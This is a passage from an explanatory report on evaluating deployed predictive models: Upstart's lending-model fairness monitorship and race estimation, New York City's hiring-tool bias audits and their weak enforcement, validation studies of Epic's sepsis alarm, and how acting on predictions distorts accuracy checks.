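At Upstart, the approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in the first and third quarters of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. Women were also approved less often than men, but their ratio stayed above 0.90. The monitor found no meaningful disparity in interest rates. It measured that disparity as the difference between group averages divided by the standard deviation across all applicants, with a limit of 0.30. Approvals depend on interest rates, because Upstart's system turns predicted risk into a rate and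 rejects anyone whose rate is above every eligible bank's maximum. With the same model, a gap between groups will therefore tend to appear in approvals at a bank with a low maximum and in interest rates at a bank with a high one.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

All these figures depend on knowing each applicant's race, which US lenders generally may not ask about outside the mortgage market. (EU rules on sensitive data create a similar difficulty.) Upstart and the monitor used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race in two steps. It starts with how people with the applicant's surname describe their race in the census, then adjusts those shares for the applicant's neighborhood:

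P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. An applicant with that surname lives in a neighborhood that is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The odds that the applicant is Black rather than white are 0.5 × 3 to 0.5 × 1, or 3 to 1, which is a 75% probability. The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

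The monitor divided each person among the groups by probability instead of assigning them to the most likely one, so it counted this applicant as 0.75 of a Black applicant and 0.25 of a white one. It did not test for disparities affecting American Indian and multiracial applicants because the estimates for these groups were too unreliable to use.

Splitting people in this way can make a gap look smaller than it is. Take the lender with a true AIR of 0.85, and suppose that 1,000 of its applicants each have an 80% probability of being Black and the other 4,000 each have a 5% probability. These probabilities are exactly right on average, since they add up to 1,000 Black applicants. If Black applicants have a 34% approval rate and white applicants 40% in both sets, the lender will approve 352 people in the smaller set and 1,588 in the larger one. The weighted approval rates are:

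Black: (0.80 × 352 + 0.05 × 1,588) / 1,000 = 36.1%

White: (0.20 × 352 + 0.95 × 1,588) / 4,000 = 39.5%

The estimated AIR is 0.91, so the lender passes a test it should have failed. Each group's estimated approval rate includes some approvals from the other group, which pulls the two rates together. This bias in the estimate would disappear if Black and white people with the same surname and neighborhood had the same chance of approval.

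The measured gap can also be too large. Some lenders count only people whose estimated probability of belonging to a racial group is above a cutoff, such as 80%. For Black applicants, that mostly selects people in heavily segregated neighborhoods. If those people are poorer than other Black applicants, the lender will overestimate the gap.

If the estimates are biased toward equality, the true ratio for Black applicants is even further below 0.90, so Upstart's result for that group would still hold. A ratio slightly above 0.90 for another group is less reassuring, because the true ratio could be below 0.90.

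### The search for a less discriminatory model

After finding a disparity, the monitor looked for an alternative model that would reduce the disparity while serving Upstart's business about as well. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the third report, describes the search. Software tried many subsets of the model's existing inputs, then tuned the training settings and retrained the model. The monitor recorded the accuracy and disparities of each resulting model. It used estimated race to compare the models, but none of them used race as an input.

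A candidate also could not create a new disparity large enough to matter for another group, or predict risk much less accurately for any protected group. The 0.90 limit prevents small losses for one group from blocking every improvement for another. In the monitor's hypothetical example, an alternative raises the AIR for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers it for women from 0.99 to 0.98. Without the limit, the small drop for women might rule out the alternative.

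Upstart measures accuracy with a confidential "Error Metric," in which lower is better. It covers both defaults and early repayment, which also affects what investors earn. The monitor concentrated on two candidates:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error Metric | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| AIR for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
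| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Prediction of default alone | About the same | Worse overall |

Model 4 would have rejected fewer people who were going to repay, but it would also have approved more people who were going to default, and a loan that someone can't repay harms the borrower too. The profit estimates are less reliable than they look because they treat the existing model's predictions as the truth, although that model predicted too many defaults in one check on loans from 2017 and early 2018. The estimates also leave out people that model rejected who would have repaid.

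The monitor, Relman Colfax, would probably have recommended Model 2. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the comparison was with a version no longer in use. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart apply the method to future updates.

### How much accuracy a lender should give up

Upstart accepted most of that recommendation but not the monitor's standard for deciding when an alternative is accurate enough. Both sides tested models on several portions of past loans, called folds, held back from training. Upstart compares two models on the same folds and asks whether one is reliably better. The monitor instead estimated how much the existing model's average error would likely vary on fresh data. This estimate, the standard error, was 10 points, so the monitor accepted any alternative whose average error was no more than 10 points worse.

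The monitor and Upstart could disagree about the same results. In an invented example, the existing model's errors on five folds are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's are 5 points higher on each. The monitor would accept the alternative because the difference is smaller than the standard error of the existing model's average, which is about 7 points. Upstart would reject it because it did worse on every fold.

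Upstart's comparison is the better test of which model is more accurate, because some folds are harder for both models and pairing the results removes that shared variation. The monitor, Relman Colfax, was asking whether such a difference matters in use. It argued that when Upstart launched the existing model, it accepted the chance that the model's error would turn out 10 points worse than expected, so it could not reasonably call a model useless for being 5 points worse. Relman Colfax also warned that lenders would "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model if it had to perform exactly as well as the existing one. Developers have already tuned the existing model to do as well as possible on the chosen measure, so nearly any alternative will score a little lower.

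The monitor supported its case with an experiment on later loans. An alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from 2014 to 2018 was only 0.4 points worse on loans from the first quarter of 2019, and it did better on two of five portions of the later data. This result is suggestive, but the experiment covered a single quarter and used a simplified version of the model. The monitor had also used data from after 2018 to decide which variables to drop, which may have helped the alternative.

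Upstart replied that, unlike an ordinary lender, it depends on capital from banks and investors who pay close attention to accuracy. It feared that the monitor's standard would make its models unacceptably worse. The estimated 3.6% fall in profit partly supports this concern. The company also called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge" in a statement reported in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

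The monitor's 10-point limit is weak because it depends on a standard error, which shrinks as the amount of testing grows, even though adding folds does not change the cost of a bad prediction. With the 15 folds that Upstart normally uses, the limit would be about 5 points. Model 2 passes under either limit, but only narrowly at 5 points. A more defensible approach, which Relman Colfax reports that some lenders already use, is to tolerate the same loss of accuracy that the lender would accept in routine monitoring before rebuilding a model. The lender has already set that tolerance for reasons unrelated to race.

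The 2024 report records no agreement on this point. Upstart adopted the 0.90 limit and enhanced its disparate-impact testing before every model update. It also developed a new method that uses a second model to search for disparities and feeds the results back into training. Because of the cost, Upstart planned to use the method on approval gaps only when the AIR fell below 0.80, unless the lending model also overestimated a protected group's risk of default. The monitor did not validate the new method.

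### The law after the 2026 change to Regulation B

The monitor's standard was partly a prediction of what a court would require under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has since rejected the view that the Act covers disparate impact. In November 2025 it proposed removing the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Act, and it published the final rule on April 22, 2026, effective July 21. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the CFPB adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it. The deleted text dated from 1977. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* connects the change to an April 2025 executive order that directed agencies to stop using disparate impact in guidance, regulation and enforcement.

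The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The CFPB argues that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether judges will accept this reading, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicts that state attorneys general or consumer groups will file lawsuits that could take years.

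A lender like Upstart still can't use race or a close proxy for it, but Regulation B no longer supports the search for a less discriminatory model. The CFPB notes that the rule leaves the Fair Housing Act and state disparate-impact laws unchanged, but that Act covers home loans and not most personal loans. The rule also limits special purpose credit programs, which let lenders offer better terms to disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed such a program during the monitorship as another way to help underserved applicants, though the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it.

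State law now matters more, and American Banker names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. Campbell alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting model for disparate impact, and that its use of the average default rate at an applicant's college had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models, keep written policies for governing them and report to the attorney general. A national lender that stopped testing because of the federal rule would still risk legal action in Massachusetts.

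### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of them by dividing the category's selection rate by that of the most selected category. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category scoring above the median. The calculation resembles the AIR, except that the comparison group is whichever category had the highest rate in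 that audit, so the group can change from year to year.

The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.50 complies by publishing the figure, although someone suing under federal employment law may use it as evidence. The employer doesn't have to look for a less discriminatory tool, and the audit doesn't test whether the tool's scores predict job performance.

Employers have some choice over the data used in an audit, which are normally records of real candidates. Under the city's rules, an employer can rely on an audit that pools records from several employers if the employer contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few real records for a statistically significant result, the audit can use test data, but the summary must explain why and describe where the data came from. Auditors may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of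 the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an audit can also exclude some historical data, such as particular time periods, if the summary discloses this, and that the rules leave much of the choice of evidence to the auditor.

Pooling can conceal a serious disparity. Consider one vendor's tool screening for two jobs:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Black rate / white rate |
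|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 600 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 1.33 |
| Finance job | 200 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 | 0.57 |
| Both jobs | 800 of 2,000 | 800 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

A hiring tool's combined figures can show perfect equality even when the tool disadvantages Black applicants for a particular job, such as one in finance. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that Stanford University researchers found roughly this pattern in 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor. Averages across all positions had hidden the fact that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the tool put their group at a disadvantage under the four-fifths rule.

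### Missing audits and weak enforcement

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit.

An employer with no published audit may still have complied with the law. It might not use an automated hiring tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. That definition depends on how much weight the employer gives the output, so two companies can use identical software and only one might need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether there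 should have been one.

The published audits are poor evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers have a reason to withhold bad results. Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80, but in a companion study, auditors reported that many tools on the market fall below 0.80 and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The audits also omitted 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the omissions affected Indigenous groups.

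The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The auditors also found that the agency did not routinely check whether employers had renewed their audits each year, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

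The agency agreed to monitor the yearly requirement and review audits more carefully. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, a serious limitation because rejected candidates may not know that software was involved. Its approach may be changing under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities.

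### Audit results after retraining

Unlike most measures of accuracy, a selection or approval ratio can be calculated without waiting for outcomes. A lender can run last month's applications through a newly retrained model and calculate the AIR before the model makes any real decisions, so there is little excuse for relying on the old version's ratio.

Even if the model is not retrained, its adverse impact ratio (AIR) can soon change because different people apply, a bank lowers its maximum interest rate, or the company adjusts the model's output for the economy. In the first quarter of 2021, the monitor found that Hispanic applicants to Upstart had a favorable AIR. A year later, Upstart reported an unfavorable one, though it was still not below 0.90. The earlier result did not predict the later one, although some of the difference may come from how the monitor and Upstart each calculated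 the ratio.

It takes longer to learn whether a fairer alternative would have been accurate enough. Tests on past loans give an immediate estimate, but the monitor's experiment showed how much the difference between two models can change on later loans. A lender that retrains every month can know the current version's approval gap while still waiting to learn how much accuracy it would have lost by using a model with a smaller gap.

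Relman Colfax dealt with the problem by asking Upstart to adopt a testing procedure that an outsider could repeat and verify. A sound procedure remains useful after a model is replaced, but someone still has to check whether the company follows it and what each test finds. The monitorship ended in March 2024, so it does not check later versions.

Local Law 144 requires employers to have a hiring tool audited once a year, however often the vendor retrains it. An audit of a year's records can average over many versions of the tool. Suppose a tool selects 40% of applicants in the category with the highest selection rate every month. It selects 38% of another group for eleven months, then a new version lowers that group's rate to 28%. The new version has an impact ratio of 0.70, but the ratio for the whole year is 0.93 if each group has the same number of applicants every month. Separating the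 results by version would reveal the drop, although one month's applicants for a single job may be too few to show whether it is real.

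## A sepsis alarm that did worse in hospitals than its developer reported

Hospitals, like employers, often buy a model from a vendor and rely on tests that the vendor ran somewhere else. The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case where this went wrong. Epic Systems, whose electronic health records are used by more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018. It scores each adult patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and staff get an alert when a score reaches a threshold the hospital picks. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers at the University of Michigan later got 0.63 on their own hospital's patients.

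### Five kinds of evidence

Researchers usually test a clinical model in stages, which get slower and closer to ordinary care.

| Test | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | Score old records from the hospitals that supplied the training data | Whether the model works on similar patients | Whether it works anywhere else |
| Another site | Score old records from a hospital that had no part in development | Whether the accuracy carries over | Whether live data are as complete as old records |
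| Silent running | Run the model live but hide the scores from staff | Accuracy on live data, before anyone reacts to an alert | What staff would do with the alerts |
| Prospective study in live care | Show staff the alerts and record what follows | Alert burden and staff response | Whether patients would have done as well without the alerts |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide which patients or wards get alerts | Whether the alerts change treatment or survival | Whether the result holds elsewhere, or for a later version |

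A later stage doesn't replace an earlier one, because an accurate alarm isn't necessarily a beneficial one. Even a very accurate alarm may save nobody if it only flags cases that doctors already know about. Silent running also measures accuracy more cleanly than live use, in which prompt treatment may prevent the sepsis that an alert predicted.

### The first version at Michigan

Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at Michigan published their test of it in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They analyzed about 38,500 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. They counted an alert whenever the model's score reached six, the threshold Michigan used.

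The score reached six in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, which gives the sensitivity of 33% and positive predictive value of 12% that Fierce Healthcare reported. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Picking 18% of patients at random would catch about 18% of sepsis cases, so the score did better than chance. But it missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, and most of those it caught received antibiotics promptly anyway. Only 183 patients, or 7% of those with sepsis, had an alert and did not receive timely antibiotics.

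The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Singh traced the gap between the two AUROC figures to Epic's labels. Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Part of the gap is therefore due to the change in definition rather than the change of hospital.

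But the model's performance also depends on the hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, which makes a large referral hospital like Michigan's a hard test.

Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that Michigan's threshold was low, suitable for a rapid-response team willing to check many patients, and that a higher one would give ordinary doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also have caught fewer than 33% of cases, and neither moving the threshold nor rescaling the score would have changed the AUROC of 0.63. Epic responded better to the charge of secrecy, saying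 that customers could see the model's full formula and its accuracy figures.

### Scores from before anyone suspected sepsis

Suppose a patient's score is 3 at 1:00. At 2:00, a doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Antibiotics are one of the model's inputs, so the score rises to 13 by 2:20. At 3:00, the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The model is credited with 40 minutes' warning, even though the doctor had acted before the alert appeared.

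*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy came from scores like that one. The researchers used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. For each stay they took the highest score up to a cutoff, then moved the cutoff earlier. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff suspected sepsis.

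| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

All three rows describe the same model at the same hospital. The results in the top row look excellent, but they include scores from after the patient already had sepsis. The middle row shows the usual way to test such a model, which is still too generous because 85% of patients with sepsis had one of the four orders before they met the criteria. The bottom row is the one that matters to a nurse who needs new information. In that row, an alert was right about as often as a random pick from the ward would be.

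Kamran and colleagues concluded that the model relied heavily on clinicians' own suspicions. The fall in its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because early prediction is also harder. They built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. So more than half of the drop may have nothing to do with copying the doctors. The AUROC could also fall below 0.5 without the alarm being perverse, because a patient without sepsis could have days to reach a high score, while half of those with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of arriving. The alarm's poor early performance still matters, because a nurse can't use a warning that comes too late.

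A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows, and had published on how it helped patients. A low AUROC doesn't by itself disprove that claim of benefit. But Kamran and colleagues cite one hospital study in which patients with sepsis didn't get antibiotics any sooner when staff used the model.

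### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems just after it went live, setting each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases.

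| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

For the new version, the independent results match or beat the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version kept running in the background with its alerts hidden, and it did worse than the new one at every site. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so at the best site it did about as well as Epic had originally reported. When Wong and colleagues ignored scores from after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90.

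Leaving out some sepsis cases raised the model's measured detection rate. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded everyone who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. At Michigan, this removed 30% of cases. The model caught 60% of the rest, or 42% of all patients with sepsis.

The labels also depend on what doctors do. Under the study's Sepsis-3 definition, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics, so sepsis that nobody treats is not counted. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, it helps create the label that counts it as correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed level after the new version went live, which suggests that this effect was small. They wanted to run both versions silently but could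 not, because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston, did run the new version silently, scoring 198,494 encounters over less than six months in 2024 without showing staff the results. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under Medicare's definition and 0.85 under the CDC's. The patients and scores were identical under all three definitions, yet the AUROC varied nearly as much as it did between the four health systems. A hospital that quotes an accuracy figure for a sepsis model therefore has to say which definition of sepsis it used.

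An evaluation also has to specify which patients it covers. More than two thirds of the encounters in Boston were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and it's easy to give someone with sepsis a higher risk score than someone with a sprained ankle. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's timing test. Under Sepsis-3, performance did not drop when they excluded scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order, but this offers limited reassurance because they had already dated the onset of sepsis to the culture or antibiotics. Lactate tests make a better check because doctors often order one first. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, still far better than the original model's.

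An alarm that sounds before a patient meets the definition of sepsis may still come later than doctors would start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read vignettes from eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. By that standard, Emory's median warning of 1.9 hours came about five hours after treatment should have begun.

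### Counting patients or counting alerts

All the headline figures so far are based on the model's highest score in each hospital stay, but nurses have to deal with each alert as it comes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared both ways of evaluating the model on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, where the new version was running silently without local retraining. When the researchers evaluated it once per stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were 6 false alerts for each true one. When they instead took the highest score from the previous two hours, at each hour of the stay, and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

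Wong's and Dutta's teams also judged individual predictions and got better results, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within 4 to 12 hours. Local retraining may explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also compared patients at the same hour of their stay, which removes easy comparisons between a new arrival and someone recovering in their second week. Even at Wong's four sites, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours.

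Silencing repeat alerts for a while, the remedy Wong and colleagues recommend, can make the alarm less accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the average AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which then suppresses the alert they need later. A hospital that tests the score without the silencing rule therefore won't know how accurate the alerts its nurses see will be.

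A single threshold also produces very different false alarm rates across age groups. At Tufts, fewer than 1% of patients under 34 without sepsis would have set off an alert, compared with 32% of those over 69. Differences by race are harder to judge. Tuttle and colleagues describe performance as similar across racial groups, but only 77 Black patients' stays involved sepsis. The model caught 60% of those stays, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Wong and colleagues had far more cases and found no group for which the model did unexpectedly badly. However, they compared AUROC, which doesn't show whether the alarm misses more cases in one group at the threshold a hospital uses.

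Local retraining limits how well any of these results apply to other hospitals. Each of the four health systems in Wong's study had fitted the model to its own patients, so a score of 20 would have set off the alarm at Michigan but at none of the other three. Good results there are evidence that Epic's design can work, but they don't validate the version at a fifth hospital. That hospital would need to test its own version, and test it again if it retrained the model. These tests require only the scores and the outcomes, not the model's formula, so an editorial published with the 2021 study seems to overstate the problem when it warns that complex models might make local testing impossible.

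### Alarms tested in live care

None of these studies shows that the Epic model saves lives. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of sepsis alarms in emergency care, found that only three of 11 studies measured patient outcomes or treatment once an alarm was in use.

One of the three concerned the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitored about 590,000 patients at five hospitals. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that staff evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. An 89% response rate is unusually high for a hospital alarm. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that, among patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they got antibiotics, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within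 three hours. But every patient in that comparison had an alert, and quick confirmation may reflect a well-staffed ward or sepsis that was easy to recognise. Either could improve survival without help from the software.

Another of the three tested COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that alerts emergency nurses. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that after the hospital introduced it, deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, and the share of patients who received the full recommended set of treatments rose by 5 points. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes over the same period, such as in staffing, training or seasonal infections, could have contributed.

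The alarm can also change which patients are diagnosed with sepsis. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 sepsis patients a year, and 100 of them die. After it switches on an alarm, doctors also test and treat 200 patients with milder sepsis who would have recovered undiagnosed. If 100 patients still die, mortality has fallen from 10% to 8.3%, but the alarm has saved nobody. That fall is almost as large as the one reported for COMPOSER. Nothing suggests that this happened there, but comparing mortality rates before and after can't rule it out. Researchers can at least check whether the number of cases jumped, as Wong and colleagues did, or count deaths among all patients.

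*Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, a study of English hospitals, uses a stronger version of the design called an interrupted time series. Researchers record outcomes over a long period before and after the launch, so they can separate a sudden change from an existing trend. They still can't distinguish the alarm's effect from the effect of something else that began in the same month.

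Random assignment deals with most of these problems. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two randomised trials of sepsis alarms:

- In a US emergency department, 598 patients with sepsis got either standard care or care with a warning flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, up from 22.5.
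- In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, although the median wait fell by only four minutes.

The US result is encouraging, but the trial can't separate the effect of the flag from that of the pharmacist.

A much larger trial tested a far simpler alarm. In five Saudi hospitals, software calculated the quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (qSOFA), a three-item bedside score, for about 60,000 patients on 45 wards. At first, it ran silently on every ward. Every two months, the researchers made the alerts visible on five more wards, in random order, so they could compare those wards with wards where the alerts were still hidden during the same weeks. The alerts reduced in-hospital deaths within 90 days, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024),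 and patients with an alert were more likely to get a lactate test and intravenous fluids.

Wong and colleagues rate Epic's new version as more accurate than qSOFA. But qSOFA has better evidence of benefit, perhaps because the Saudi trial trained staff to respond to alerts and expected them to acknowledge each one. The three-item qSOFA score also never changes, so the result of the 22-month trial still applies to it. A model retrained every quarter would have gone through about seven versions in that time.

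*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) is the newest randomised trial in this area. It tests whether hospitals give better sepsis care when language models measure the quality of that care in near real time, and it doesn't involve an alarm.

### Hospitals that don't check

The same model can do well at one hospital and badly at another, so each hospital needs its own test. The most recent national figures on such tests are from 2024, when 71% of hospitals with predictive models had checked all or most of them for accuracy and 57% had done so for bias, up from the 61% and 44% that Healthcare Dive reported for 2023. Only 58% had evaluated all or most of their models after deployment. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026)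 reports that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025 but doesn't cover evaluation.

The 2024 averages conceal a wide divide:

| Hospitals that checked all or most models | Accuracy | Bias | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Epic's customers | 80% | 64% | 63% |
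| Other vendors' customers | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Money and expertise probably explain much of this. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals in the 2023 survey that built their own models were more likely to test them locally, which the researchers attributed to the two jobs needing similar skills. A small hospital without a data scientist has to trust the vendor. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* points out that well-resourced systems also did more checking than hospitals in the most deprived areas, so the patients who already get the least may also be the most likely to be monitored by an untested alarm.

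In 2024, 15% of hospitals couldn't say whether anyone had checked their models for accuracy, and 21% couldn't say whether anyone had checked for bias. Even a yes may not mean much, because the survey records how many models a hospital has evaluated but not how it evaluated them. A hospital that tested Epic's first model on scores from the whole stay, and got the AUROC of 0.87 that Kamran and colleagues found at Michigan, could truthfully have answered that it had checked.

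## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome used to check it

A hospital can check its model by comparing the predictions with what later happened to the patients, but this is a fair test only if the predictions don't affect the outcomes. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that a hospital alarm is supposed to change what it predicts. If a nurse responds to an alert and the treatment works, the patient never deteriorates, and the alert goes into the records as a false alarm. Lenders have a related problem because they have no repayment records for the applicants they reject.

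### A successful alarm looks inaccurate

Suppose an alarm flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 60 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 20 of the other 900. Staff treat everyone the alarm flags, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations expected in that group.

| | If nobody acted on the alarm | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
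| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 75% (60 of 80) | 60% (30 of 50) |
| Specificity | 96% (880 of 920) | 93% (880 of 950) |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Treatment prompted by the alarm prevented deterioration in 30 patients, yet every measure of the alarm's accuracy is worse. A more effective treatment would make the alarm look even less accurate. If treatment prevented 90% of the deteriorations among flagged patients, the positive predictive value would be 6% and the sensitivity 23%.

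Another hospital's alarm might also flag 100 patients, but with only 30 of them ever going to deteriorate and a treatment that does nothing. Its figures would match the right-hand column exactly. The first hospital should keep its alarm and the second should probably switch its alarm off, but nobody can tell which hospital is which from the scores and outcomes alone.

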